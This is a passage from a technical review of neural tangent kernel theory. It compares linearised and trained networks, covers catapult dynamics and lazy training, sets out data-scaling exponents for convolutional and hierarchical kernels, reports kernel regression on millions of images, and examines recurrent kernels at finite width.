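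| Network | Images | Standard | Linearised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5 | 42.3 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| AlexNet | Ten kinds of snake | 53.8 | 35.2 |
| AlexNet, 4 times wider | Ten kinds of snake | 57.0 | 39.2 |

Extra width nearly closed the gap on MNIST but left a gap of 13 points on CIFAR-10. The gap also narrowed slightly on the snake dataset, but that could be chance because the test set has only 500 images.

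Part of each gap arises because the linearised networks could not fit their training images. The linearised LeNet classified only 42.9% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. Fitting ten outputs for each of 50,000 images imposes 500,000 conditions, which a linear model with LeNet's about 60,000 weights cannot meet in general. The infinite-width kernel does not have this limitation, so these results count more against the empirical NTK of a narrow network than against the infinite-width NTK.

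### How far the kernel moves

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the empirical NTK of residual networks and other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If $H_t$ is the kernel matrix at time $t$ and $\|H_t\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the distance between the kernels at two times is

$$D(t,t')=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H_tH_{t'}^\top)}{\|H_t\|\,\|H_{t'}\|}.$$

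The measure of change in the kernel is 0 if one kernel matrix is a multiple of the other, so it ignores changes of overall scale. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training set) and then more slowly, at a constant rate.

To test whether these changes were useful, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally for a while, then linearised it and trained only the linear model. The kernel taken after three or four epochs outperformed the initial one by a factor of 3, and the kernel taken after 15% to 45% of the training time performed as well as the fully trained network. A fixed kernel can therefore describe the later part of training, but only if the network has first learned that kernel from the data.

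Training also changes the hidden layers. In *Why bigger is not always better*, Aitchison trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using the architecture whose NNGP kernel Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had computed. Aitchison compared the similarity between pairs of test images in each hidden layer with the similarity the infinite-width formula gives. The two correlated strongly in every layer before training, but afterward the correlation was about 0.5 at the first layer and fell almost to zero at the top.

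The trained layers increasingly matched a different kernel, which is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise. The last layer's similarity matrix had about ten large eigenvalues, one for each class, whereas the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel decayed smoothly in every layer. The networks had therefore learned features, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

### Learning rates above the critical value

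With a constant kernel, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error along each kernel eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The error shrinks only if $\eta<2/\lambda$, so the largest eigenvalue sets the critical learning rate. Lee, Xiao and colleagues' theorem uses the slightly stricter bound $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$. Above the critical rate, the linearised network diverges, but *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) reports that a real network can still converge, through what it calls the catapult mechanism.

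A linear network with one hidden layer and a single training example is enough to show how it works. Let the input be 1, the target 0 and the output $f=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i a_ib_i$. The tangent kernel is then the single number $\lambda=\frac1n\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2)$. One gradient step on the loss $f^2/2$ gives

$$f_{t+1}=f_t\Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(4-\eta\lambda_t).$$

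While $f$ is of order 1, the kernel changes by only about $1/n$ per step. But if $\eta\lambda$ is between 2 and 4, $f$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains that once $f$ reaches order $\sqrt n$, the kernel starts to fall by an amount of order 1. It keeps falling until $\eta\lambda$ is below 2, and then $f$ converges.

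In a network with 1,000 units, an initial kernel of $\lambda_0=2$ and an initial output of $f_0=1$, a learning rate of $\eta=1.25$ is above the critical rate of 1. The output reaches a size of about 10 after seven steps, when the loss is about 110 times its initial value. The output then settles at 0, and the kernel ends at 1.02, roughly half its starting value. A network with a million units takes eight or nine steps longer to reach the peak, but its kernel ends at almost the same value. Making the network wider only delays the change, and at infinite width the output would grow forever.

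In this model, training diverges if $\eta$ exceeds $4/\lambda_0$. The 2020 experiments found the same pattern in deep networks. The kernel eigenvalue stayed constant at learning rates below the critical rate, and the loss rose temporarily at rates above it, but the networks tolerated larger learning rates than the model predicts. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) proves that this intermediate phase exists for two other classes of models.

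### Weight decay, long training and cross-entropy

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $s$ multiplies the tangent kernel by $s^{2L}$. With four hidden layers, reducing the weights by 10% shrinks the kernel to 43% of its original size, however wide the network is.

Weight decay shrinks the contribution of the random initial weights. The gradients of the loss counteract the decay, but what they add to the weights depends on the training labels. Even weak decay has a large effect over a long run. Samarin and colleagues used a decay constant of $5\times10^{-5}$ on CIFAR-10. With their momentum, batch size and learning rates, this reduces the contribution of the initial weights to about 7% after 100 epochs. They did not vary the constant, so their results do not isolate its effect.

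Long training matters because a network removes some parts of its error much later than others. In the linearised network, removing an error $r$ along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ takes time of order $1/\lambda$ and moves the weights a distance $r/\sqrt\lambda$. If the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, removing the same error takes 100 times as long and moves the weights ten times as far. Larger training sets usually add more small eigenvalues, which may explain why Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the linear approximation gets worse with more examples. With squared loss and a fixed training set, the total distance is still finite, so a wide enough network can stay close to its linearisation throughout training.

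Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, removes this guarantee. It reaches zero only if the outputs grow without limit. For one example with loss $\log(1+e^{-f})$ and a constant kernel $\Theta$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{\Theta}{1+e^{f}},$$

so $f$ eventually grows like $\log(\Theta t)$. The weights have to keep moving, and at any finite width they must at some point leave the region where the linear approximation is accurate. This can take very long, since raising the output from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5. Lee, Xiao and colleagues observed that the mismatch under cross-entropy became much worse late in training if the two models had already separated before this steady growth began. Samarin and colleagues used squared loss partly to avoid the problem.

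### Depth comparable to width

In a finite network each layer adds its own random error to the kernel, and the errors accumulate. For a fully connected linear network, Aitchison calculated that the similarity of an input with itself, which has mean 1, has a variance of about

$$\frac{2(L+1)}{n},$$

where $L+1$ is the number of layers. With 16 layers, the standard deviation is about 0.18 at width 1,024 and 0.5 at width 128. What matters is the ratio of depth to width, so doubling the depth requires doubling the width to keep the same precision. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, cite similar results for the NTK, whose fluctuations exceed its mean when this ratio is large.

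Weight sharing increases the kernel's variance at initialisation, because a locally connected network averages over independent filters at different pixels and a convolutional network does not. Aitchison argues that the data can also change a kernel more easily if it varies more at initialisation. This could explain why only the networks with weight sharing clearly outperformed their kernels in Novak and colleagues' experiments.

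### One network, two regimes

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that multiplying a network's output by a large constant $\alpha$ can keep it in the kernel regime. A minimal example has one hidden unit and two weights, $a$ and $b$. For the input 1, the hidden unit's activity is $a$ and the output is $F=\alpha(ab-1)$. Both weights start at 1, and the target is 1. Gradient flow keeps the weights equal, and training ends when $ab=1+1/\alpha$. The tangent kernel is $\alpha^2(a^2+b^2)$, so it grows by a factor of $1+1/\alpha$ during training.

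| Output scale $\alpha$ | Final kernel relative to initial kernel | Hidden activity after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.005 |

Every row has the same architecture, data and final output. The hidden representation more than triples at $\alpha=0.1$ but hardly changes at $\alpha=100$, even though the network has a width of one.

Widening a network in the NTK parameterisation acts through the same mechanism, because it also raises the output scale. The parameterisation divides a sum over $n$ units by $\sqrt n$, which equals the average over units multiplied by $\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ instead keeps the scale fixed and allows feature learning at infinite width, which other theories describe.

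Chizat and colleagues used the output scale to push widened convolutional networks into the kernel regime on CIFAR-10. According to figures collected by Samarin and colleagues, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for an 18-layer residual network. Chizat and colleagues concluded that training in this regime, which they call lazy training, is unlikely to explain the success of such networks.

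The test is reliable only with plain gradient descent. *Unintended Effects on Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Neural Network* (2021) warns that it can mislead with adaptive optimisers, which set the size of each step from recent gradients. Changing $\alpha$ also changes how these optimisers behave, which may explain any difference in accuracy.

### How wide is wide enough?

Zhu's theorem of November 2026 requires $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ units, nearly all of them to bound how far the kernel drifts during training. With 16 examples, about $2\times10^8$ units are enough to ensure that the kernel starts close to its limit. The number needed to bound the drift grows roughly as $m^4/\lambda_0^4$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. In Zhu's examples $\lambda_0$ is around 0.05, so the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ alone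 is about 160,000.

Even for 16 examples, the theorem requires a width about a trillion times the 2,048 units at which Lee, Xiao and colleagues saw close agreement on 256 examples, though it does not cover their deeper ReLU network. The proof has to cover the worst case at every step, which rarely occurs in actual training.

A width that is sufficient for one purpose may be too small for another. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested three practical uses of the kernel regime. The first was natural gradient descent, an optimisation method that should converge much faster than ordinary gradient descent if the network is nearly linear. A known theorem guarantees this if the initial kernel matrix is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, and the matrix of output gradients changes by no more than $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}/6$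 anywhere within a certain distance of the initial weights.

For a network with one hidden layer and 16 training examples, the kernel matrix became safely positive definite at a width of about 500, but the condition limiting how much the gradients change failed at every width up to 10 million. In theory, this change shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the width, so halving it takes 64 times the width. For a 10-layer convolutional residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and adding images made it worse.

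These failures mean the guarantee does not apply, but they do not prove the networks left the kernel regime. The conditions are sufficient, and Wenger and colleagues checked them at random points around the initial weights. Training follows a single path, which may avoid the regions where the gradients change most, so the failures are compatible with the close agreement that Lee, Xiao and colleagues observed.

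The other two uses were uncertainty and continual learning. In the kernel regime, the Gaussian process variance would measure a network's uncertainty, and some algorithms for sequential decisions rely on this. In continual learning, a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. The NTK would measure the similarity between tasks and so predict the forgetting. Wenger and colleagues found that, at practical widths, assumptions based on the kernel regime led neither to predictable behaviour nor to better algorithms in either area. They claim that the kernel regime is a poor explanation when the methods work, not that the methods never work.

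### The 2025 dispute

Two papers from 2025 disagree about how useful the NTK is, though both studied fully connected ReLU networks, not convolutional ones. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu and colleagues trained networks with one and two hidden layers of width 10,000 on simulated data with 15 inputs. They drew the targets from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of the one-layer network. Over 50 trials, the average root-mean-square test error was 0.207 for the one-layer network and 0.192 for the two-layer network, while regression with the matching NTKs had an error of 0.063 at both depths. Liu and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between networks and kernel regression does not hold well in practice.

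The experiment does not establish this, because the equivalence holds only once training has converged, and the paper does not report training errors. The networks trained for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.002. Targets drawn from a Gaussian process vary along every eigenvector of the kernel, including those that gradient descent fits very slowly, so the networks may have stopped training too early. If so, the NTK formula for that training time could still have predicted their outputs. A single network's random initial output also adds to its error, but probably not enough to triple it.

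Regression with the NNGP kernel uses the training data and corresponds to training the last layer. Liu and colleagues nevertheless also found it suspicious that this kernel predicted as well as the NTK, because it describes untrained networks.

St-Arnaud and colleagues defend the NTK but don't address this experiment. They argue that networks in the kernel regime do learn features, because many tiny changes in individual units can add up to a large change in the whole layer. When they trained networks with two hidden layers on text, the last hidden layer moved a distance of 4.9 from its initial state at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000.

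The numbers fit the kernel regime poorly. In that regime, a typical unit's change should shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the distance for the whole layer should stay about the same. But the distance doubled, and the root-mean-square change per unit rose from 0.049 to 0.061 instead of falling to about 0.028. These networks seem to have been outside the kernel regime, or not yet wide enough for its scaling to appear.

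St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that training changes the inner product of two inputs' hidden activities even at infinite width. In the kernel regime, however, this change is of order 1, while the inner product is a sum over $n$ units and is of order $n$. The relative change therefore goes to zero as $n$ grows, and by the usual definition the network has not learned features.

Their other result, on depth, is a stronger defence. As an infinitely wide ReLU network gets deeper, its normalised NTK tends to 1/4 for every pair of distinct inputs, so the kernel stops distinguishing similar inputs from dissimilar ones. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that predictions can still be stable and informative if the depth and the stopping time are matched to the size of the training set.

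## Do convolutional kernels and trained networks improve with data at the same rate?

In the direct comparisons made so far, trained convolutional networks improve faster with data than their kernels do. Comparing accuracy at a single training-set size can miss this, because two models that are equally accurate with 50,000 training images may differ greatly with a million. A learning curve plots test error against training-set size. Over a wide range of sizes it often follows a power law, with the error after $m$ training examples proportional to $m^{-\beta}$. Halving the error then takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many examples, or about 10 times as many for $\beta=0.3$ and 1,024 times as many for $\beta=0.1$.

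For an arbitrary continuous function of $d$ variables, $\beta$ is only about $1/d$, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. With an image of 1,000 pixels, halving the error would take $2^{1000}$ times as much data. Yet *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2021) cites values of $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 for the best classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Images must therefore have structure that the networks exploit, and the question is whether the kernels can exploit it too.

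### How eigenvalues set the exponent

Besides the eigenvectors of its matrix on the training inputs, a kernel has eigenfunctions, defined over the whole distribution $p$ of inputs:

$$\int k(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\,p(x')\,dx'=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x),\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$$

Write the target function as a sum $\sum_i c_i\phi_i$. Regression needs fewer examples to learn a component with a large eigenvalue. As a rough rule, when there is no noise, $m$ examples are enough for the first $m$ components, and the error is what remains:

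$$\text{error}(m)\approx\sum_{i>m}c_i^2 .$$

If $c_i^2$ falls as $i^{-b}$, the error falls as $m^{-(b-1)}$. Regression learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first, so the error falls quickly when those components make up most of the target.

The rule requires the eigenvalues to decay fast enough (if $\lambda_i$ falls as $i^{-a}$, then $2a$ must exceed $b-1$). It comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, though it has been proved for some kernels with inputs on a regular grid.

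### Patch size matters, image size does not

Favero and colleagues used this rule to separate the effects of locality and weight sharing. Their target is a sum of random functions, each of which depends on a patch of $t$ adjacent pixels. The kernel is modelled on the NTK of a network with one hidden layer and filters of $s$ pixels. If the filters are at least as wide as the target's patches, and the target is not too smooth compared with the kernel,

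$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{s},$$

where $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the patch functions.

A counting argument explains the result. The eigenfunctions are waves on patches, and their eigenvalues fall as the frequency rises. The number of waves with frequency below $k$ grows as $k^s$, so $m$ examples are enough to learn frequencies up to about $m^{1/s}$. The part of the target above frequency $k$ shrinks as $k^{-\alpha}$, so substituting $k=m^{1/s}$ gives an error that scales as $m^{-\alpha/s}$. This rate does not depend on the number of pixels in the image. With $\alpha=1$, halving the error takes 8 times the data for filters of three pixels and 512 times for filters of nine. Filters narrower than the target's patches cannot represent the target, so the error stops falling.

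The exponent is the same for flattened and pooled readouts. If the target applies the same function to every patch, the flattened kernel has to learn that function separately at each position, so it needs more examples than the pooled kernel by a factor equal to the number of patches. Mori and Weber's model of online gradient descent has the same factor. In simulations, Favero and colleagues found these predictions accurate with a few hundred examples or more. On CIFAR-10, too, the error of flattened kernels fell faster when the filters were smaller.

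### What pooling saves

*Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (Misiakiewicz and Mei, 2021) calculates how many examples each kind of kernel needs to learn a target function. The images are rings of $d$ pixels, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The target is a polynomial of degree $\ell$ that does not change when the image shifts, and each of its terms multiplies pixels from a single patch of $s$ pixels. The last column uses the sizes from the paper's simulation, $d=30$, $s=10$ and $\ell=3$, with local pooling over $\omega=5$ pixels. All the figures omit constant factors.

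| Kernel | Examples needed | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $d^{\ell}$ | 27,000 |
| Convolutional, flattened | $d\,s^{\ell-1}$ | 3,000 |
| Full-image filters, global pooling | $d^{\ell-1}$ | 900 |
| Convolutional, local pooling | $d\,s^{\ell-1}/\omega$ | 600 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | $s^{\ell-1}$ | 100 |

These numbers also come from counting. There are about $d^\ell$ ways to multiply $\ell$ pixels of the whole image, and regression needs roughly one example per candidate product. If all the pixels must lie in one patch, there are $d$ choices for the first pixel and about $s^{\ell-1}$ for the others. Global pooling treats the $d$ shifted copies of a product as one function, which reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of $d$. *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) gives an upper bound on the error with a similar reduction,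 by a factor of up to the number of positions in the image.

In the simulation, the five kernels ranked as predicted by how much data they needed. Pooling can also prevent a kernel from learning. When Misiakiewicz and Mei gave the polynomial's terms alternating signs, so that the target changed under shifts, both globally pooled kernels failed to learn it at all, while the kernels without pooling did as well as before. The theory's main weakness is that its images lack the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels found in photographs.

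### Deep kernels and hierarchical targets

A kernel with one convolutional layer can represent only sums of functions of single patches, so it cannot capture interactions between distant parts of an image. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart (2022), in *What Can Be Learnt With Wide Convolutional Neural Networks?*, analysed kernels of deep ReLU networks, which can represent such interactions. They used non-overlapping patches and no pooling to keep the algebra manageable.

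Each unit in such a network depends on a block of adjacent pixels, and the blocks get larger from layer to layer. The kernel's eigenfunctions fall into groups that match these blocks. At the same high frequency, a function of a small block has a much larger eigenvalue than a function of the whole image. A deep kernel can therefore represent global functions but learns local ones first. Functions of a few pixels that are far apart do not have this advantage.

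Suppose each patch has two pixels and is scaled to length 1, and the target depends on a block of $D$ patches and has $g$ derivatives of finite size. For large images, the proof shows that the NTK with the best noise term has an exponent of at least $2g/(2g+D+1)$. With $g=1$ and a block of four patches, this lower bound is 0.29. A fully connected kernel on an image of 1,000 pixels would have an exponent of 0.004 for the same target.

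The advantage disappears when the target depends on the whole image, even if the target has the same hierarchical structure as the network. Cagnetta, Favero and Wyart took the output of a random, infinitely wide convolutional network as the target. The best possible predictor for such a target, regression with that network's own NNGP kernel, has an exponent of only $3/500=0.006$ for 1,000 pixels. No trained network could do better, so this failure is not specific to kernels. Random deep networks are therefore poor models of what makes images learnable.

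### The random hierarchy model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a hierarchical task that networks can learn and kernels cannot. In its random hierarchy model, each of $q$ classes can produce any of $r$ strings of $s$ high-level features, much as a picture of an animal might consist of a face, a body and a background. Each feature can then produce any of $r$ strings of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The input has $d=s^L$ features, and the task is to recover the class. The $r$ strings that a feature can produce are synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the class. The rules are random but fixed, and each string can come from only one class or feature.

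The number of different inputs is

$$q\,r^{(d-1)/(s-1)},$$

which is exponential in $d$. Networks with one hidden layer had to see a sizeable fraction of all these inputs. Convolutional networks with $L+1$ layers, trained in a parameterisation that allows feature learning, needed only about

$$m^*=q\,r^L$$

examples to bring the error below a tenth of the error from guessing. This is a power of $d$. With $q=r=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, there are 16.8 million possible inputs, and 4,096 examples are enough. A fourth level would raise the number of inputs to $2.8\times10^{14}$ but the number of examples to only 32,768. Deep fully connected networks also learned the task, with about $2^L$ times as many examples.

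The networks succeed by finding synonyms. All the synonyms for one feature have the same statistical relation to the class, while strings from different features usually have different ones. Let $v$ be the number of features at each level, so that there are $rv$ possible strings at a given position. A class can arrive at that position through $r^L$ sequences of choices, or about $r^L/(rv)$ for each string. Because the rules are random, this number varies between strings by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{rv/r^L}$, and this is the signal. In a training set of $m$ examples, about $m/(qrv)$ have a given class and a given string, so the relative sampling noise is $\sqrt{qrv/m}$. The signal overtakes the noise when

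$$\frac{rv}{r^L}=\frac{qrv}{m},\qquad\text{that is, when } m=q\,r^L .$$

For a simplified network, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues showed that one gradient step with this much data gives synonyms the same hidden representation. The next layer then receives one symbol in place of $s$, so its input is $s$ times shorter, and this can repeat at every level. Measurements on full networks fit this account. Swapping synonyms in the input stopped affecting the second layer at about $q\,r^L$ examples. When the researchers changed the rules so that single strings carried no information about the class, the accuracy of deep networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

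The NTK of the matching convolutional network also benefits from the relation between strings and classes, and with few examples its test error follows the network's. But the kernel's similarity function is fixed, so it cannot merge synonyms and then repeat the process at the next level up. The kernel's error never approached zero, even when the training set contained nearly every possible input.

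How well this applies to photographs is less certain. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues consider comparable to what modern networks need on CIFAR-10. But the numbers of levels and synonyms are guesses, so the agreement is weak evidence. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) later applies the model to image generators and shows that the number of examples diffusion models need to learn such hierarchies also grows only as a power of the input size.

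### Networks against their NTKs

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured the learning curves of a network and its kernels on realistic images. They used the dogs and horses from CIFAR-5m, a collection of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The network was a Myrtle network with 64 channels in its first layer. They trained all the models with the same loss, optimiser and learning rate, in the NTK parameterisation and below the critical learning rate. At infinite width the models would be identical, so any difference between them is due to finite width.

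| Model | Exponent of classification error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage under reasonable changes to its training. Its exponent was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower. Full-batch gradient descent gave 0.294, and training without momentum gave 0.310. Networks with widths of 16 and 1,024 had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, so even the widest network's exponent was still far from its kernel's.

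Much wider networks must eventually behave like the kernel, which performs worse here. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as it widened, then began to rise towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in a second task, telling odd from even house numbers, where the training set of 1,000 images made widths up to 4,096 feasible. Earlier experiments on all of CIFAR-10 found that pooled networks generally improved with width, but those networks may have been too narrow, relative to the much larger training set, to show the rise in error.

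The network's faster rate seems to come from learning a better kernel each time it gets more data. Vyas and colleagues extracted the empirical NTK from trained networks. When they fitted this kernel to as many examples as the network had been trained on, it was about as accurate as the network. The kernel kept improving as the network was trained on more data, from 1,000 to about a million images. When they froze the kernel after 16,000 or 64,000 images, its error was lower than the initial kernel's but fell with an exponent of only about 0.1.

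The kernel also improved steadily for most of each training run, after barely improving in the first half epoch. Vyas and colleagues plotted its error against time on logarithmic scales and found no sign of the slowdown that Fort and colleagues had described after the first few epochs. Vyas and colleagues did not claim that networks beat their NTKs in this way on every dataset, and both of their main tasks have only two classes.

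### Kernel regression on five million images

Networks have the better exponent in that comparison, but kernels also keep improving over a very wide range of training set sizes. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied kernel regression to training sets about a hundred times larger than before, using all ten classes of CIFAR-5m. For five million images, the kernel matrix has $2.5\times10^{13}$ entries. Because it is symmetric, they stored only half of it, in some 500,000 blocks that took up about 100 terabytes in 64-bit precision. They split the computation over many machines and solved the linear system with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs products of the matrix with vectors. Approximations to the matrix that needed less computation were clearly less accurate.

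The table gives test accuracy in percent at the largest training set for each kernel.

| Kernel | Training images | CIFAR-5m | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 million | 78.6 | 69.9 | 54.1 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 5 million | 86.5 | 83.4 | 71.9 |
| Myrtle, with pooling | 1.6 million | 89.5 | 89.1 | 79.1 |

After a slow start below about 100 examples, the squared error of all three kernels followed a power law over four to five orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off. The exponent was smallest for the fully connected kernel, larger for the flattened one and largest for the Myrtle kernel. It was also larger on test images that more closely resembled the training images.

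The advantage of both convolutional kernels over the fully connected one fits the theory of locality. The Myrtle kernel's lead over the flattened kernel is harder to explain, because in the simple models pooling reduces the number of examples needed without changing the exponent. But the two kernels also differ in depth, preprocessing and the pooling between their layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the readout.

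Adlam and colleagues fitted these curves only for kernels, and their exponents are for squared error, so they cannot be compared with those of Vyas and colleagues. They also list an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-5m, which scored 89.4% on CIFAR-5m and 89.0% on CIFAR-10, almost identical to the Myrtle kernel's scores. So a worse exponent does not always mean a visible gap at a practical dataset size, although the architectures differ and the slope cannot be estimated from accuracy at a single size.

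They also expanded the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images twentyfold with random flips, crops and colour changes. A tuned version of the Myrtle kernel then reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10, the highest published accuracy for a pure kernel method at the time. The flattened kernel reached 81.3% and the fully connected one 64.1%. The flattened kernel did much better with one large regression than with the average of many small ones, which had given 73.2% in 2020. The best networks of each type, trained with augmentation, were still 4 to 5 points ahead. On CIFAR-10.1, the gap between the tuned kernel and the Myrtle network was about 10 points.

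Larger images are a greater obstacle than larger training sets. The computation a pooled kernel needs grows with the square of the number of pixels, so at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224, each pair of images would take 2,401 times as much computation as a CIFAR-10 pair. Adlam and colleagues tried Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The Myrtle kernel classified 44.7% of the test images correctly, while two modern networks trained without augmentation had scored 43.1% and 45.4%. The kernel's exponent was higher at full resolution than on shrunken copies of the same images.

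## Do recurrent kernels predict what recurrent networks do?

Recurrent kernels describe random recurrent networks well when the sequence is much shorter than the square root of the width, but can fail badly when it is longer than that. There is less evidence about trained recurrent networks than about trained convolutional ones. Most of it is test accuracy on small datasets, where the kernels did much better than the trained networks and so did not predict their accuracy.

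### Benchmarks on small datasets

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the recurrent NTK on 56 time-series datasets from a public archive, with tasks such as classifying heartbeats, gestures and the power use of kitchen appliances. They mostly kept to datasets with fewer than 1,000 training examples and fewer than 1,000 time steps, because kernels soon need too much computation on larger ones. All sequences within a dataset had the same length. They gave each kernel to a support vector machine, a classifier that, like kernel regression, needs only the similarities between examples.

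They also trained a GRU and two simple ReLU networks, one with Gaussian initial weights and one whose recurrent matrix started as the identity. The last column gives the share of datasets on which a model reached at least 95% of the best model's accuracy.

| Model | Average test accuracy (%) | Near the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent NTK | 80.2 | 80 |
| Gaussian kernel | 78.2 | 75 |
| Fully connected NTK | 77.7 | 66 |
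| Polynomial kernel | 77.7 | 68 |
| GRU | 69.5 | 46 |
| ReLU network, identity start | 63.1 | 21 |
| ReLU network, Gaussian start | 56.0 | 18 |

The recurrent NTK beats the plain Gaussian kernel by only 2 points, and uneven tuning may have contributed to that lead. For each dataset, cross-validation chose among 4,500 combinations of settings for the recurrent NTK, 2,700 for the fully connected NTK and 90 for the Gaussian kernel. On tabular data, changing the tuning protocol was enough to reverse a similar lead of the fully connected NTK.

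The kernel's lead over the networks is much larger, but it does not show that the kernel describes them, because then the two would have similar accuracy. The ReLU network with Gaussian weights, which matches the kernel most closely in architecture and initialisation, scored 24 points lower than the kernel. The training was also far from the conditions of the theory. The networks had 50 to 500 units per layer and trained for at most 200 epochs with an adaptive optimiser and early stopping. Their initial variances were fixed, while the kernel's were tuned for each dataset.

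Some of the networks learned almost nothing. On a dataset with four types of car, the GRU classified 26.7% of the test examples correctly and the Gaussian-start network 23.3%, about what guessing would give, while the kernel scored 83.3%. When training worked, a network could beat the kernel. The GRU classified every test example correctly on two datasets where the kernel scored 94.3% and 96.0%, and one or more of the three networks beat the kernel on at least 19 of the 56 datasets. Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the networks' poor results to the small training sets and suggest repeating the comparison on larger ones.

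The recurrent kernel has a clearer advantage when sequences differ in length, because the other kernels need the shorter ones padded with zeros. In one test, kernels predicted the next value of a noisy sine wave from segments of at least 10 steps, with only 20 segments for training. The recurrent NTK was the most accurate kernel, and its lead grew as the lengths became more varied. It was also the best kernel for predicting Google's share price, but repeating the previous day's price did better than any kernel. These tests included no trained networks.

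In their follow-up on bidirectional and averaged kernels, Alemohammad and colleagues used 90 small datasets with no time order, feeding in the columns of each table one at a time. The ten methods they compared had average accuracies between 80.9% and 82.3%. The best was a recurrent kernel that could process the columns forwards or backwards, at 82.34%, just ahead of a combination of two classical kernels at 82.25%. They chose between the NNGP kernel and the NTK for each dataset by validation accuracy, so the results do not show how well each performs alone. They did not train any recurrent networks in this study either.

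### The square root of the width

The limit theorems assume a fixed sequence length, so they do not establish how long a sequence can be at a given width before the infinite-width limit becomes inaccurate. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) answers this question for linear recurrences at initialisation.

Take a state $x$ with $n$ units, each with mean square 1 and uncorrelated with the others, and multiply it $k$ times by the same random matrix $W$. The entries of $W$ are independent complex Gaussians with variance $1/n$. (Complex weights are common in modern linear recurrent models and make the algebra simpler.) The energy after $k$ steps is the mean square of a unit,

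$$Q_{n,k}=\frac1n\,\mathbb E\,\|W^kx\|^2 .$$

The kernel recursion with $w=1$ and no further inputs predicts an energy of 1 at every step. Seleznova's exact value depends on two products, $P_+$ and $P_-$:

$$P_\pm=\prod_{j=1}^{k+1}\Big(1\pm\frac jn\Big),\qquad Q_{n,k}=\frac{n\,(P_+-P_-)}{(k+1)(k+2)}.$$

When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, $P_+$ is close to $e^{k^2/2n}$ and $P_-$ to $e^{-k^2/2n}$. With $c=k/\sqrt n$, the formula then simplifies to

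$$Q_{n,k}\approx\frac{\sinh(c^2/2)}{c^2/2}.$$

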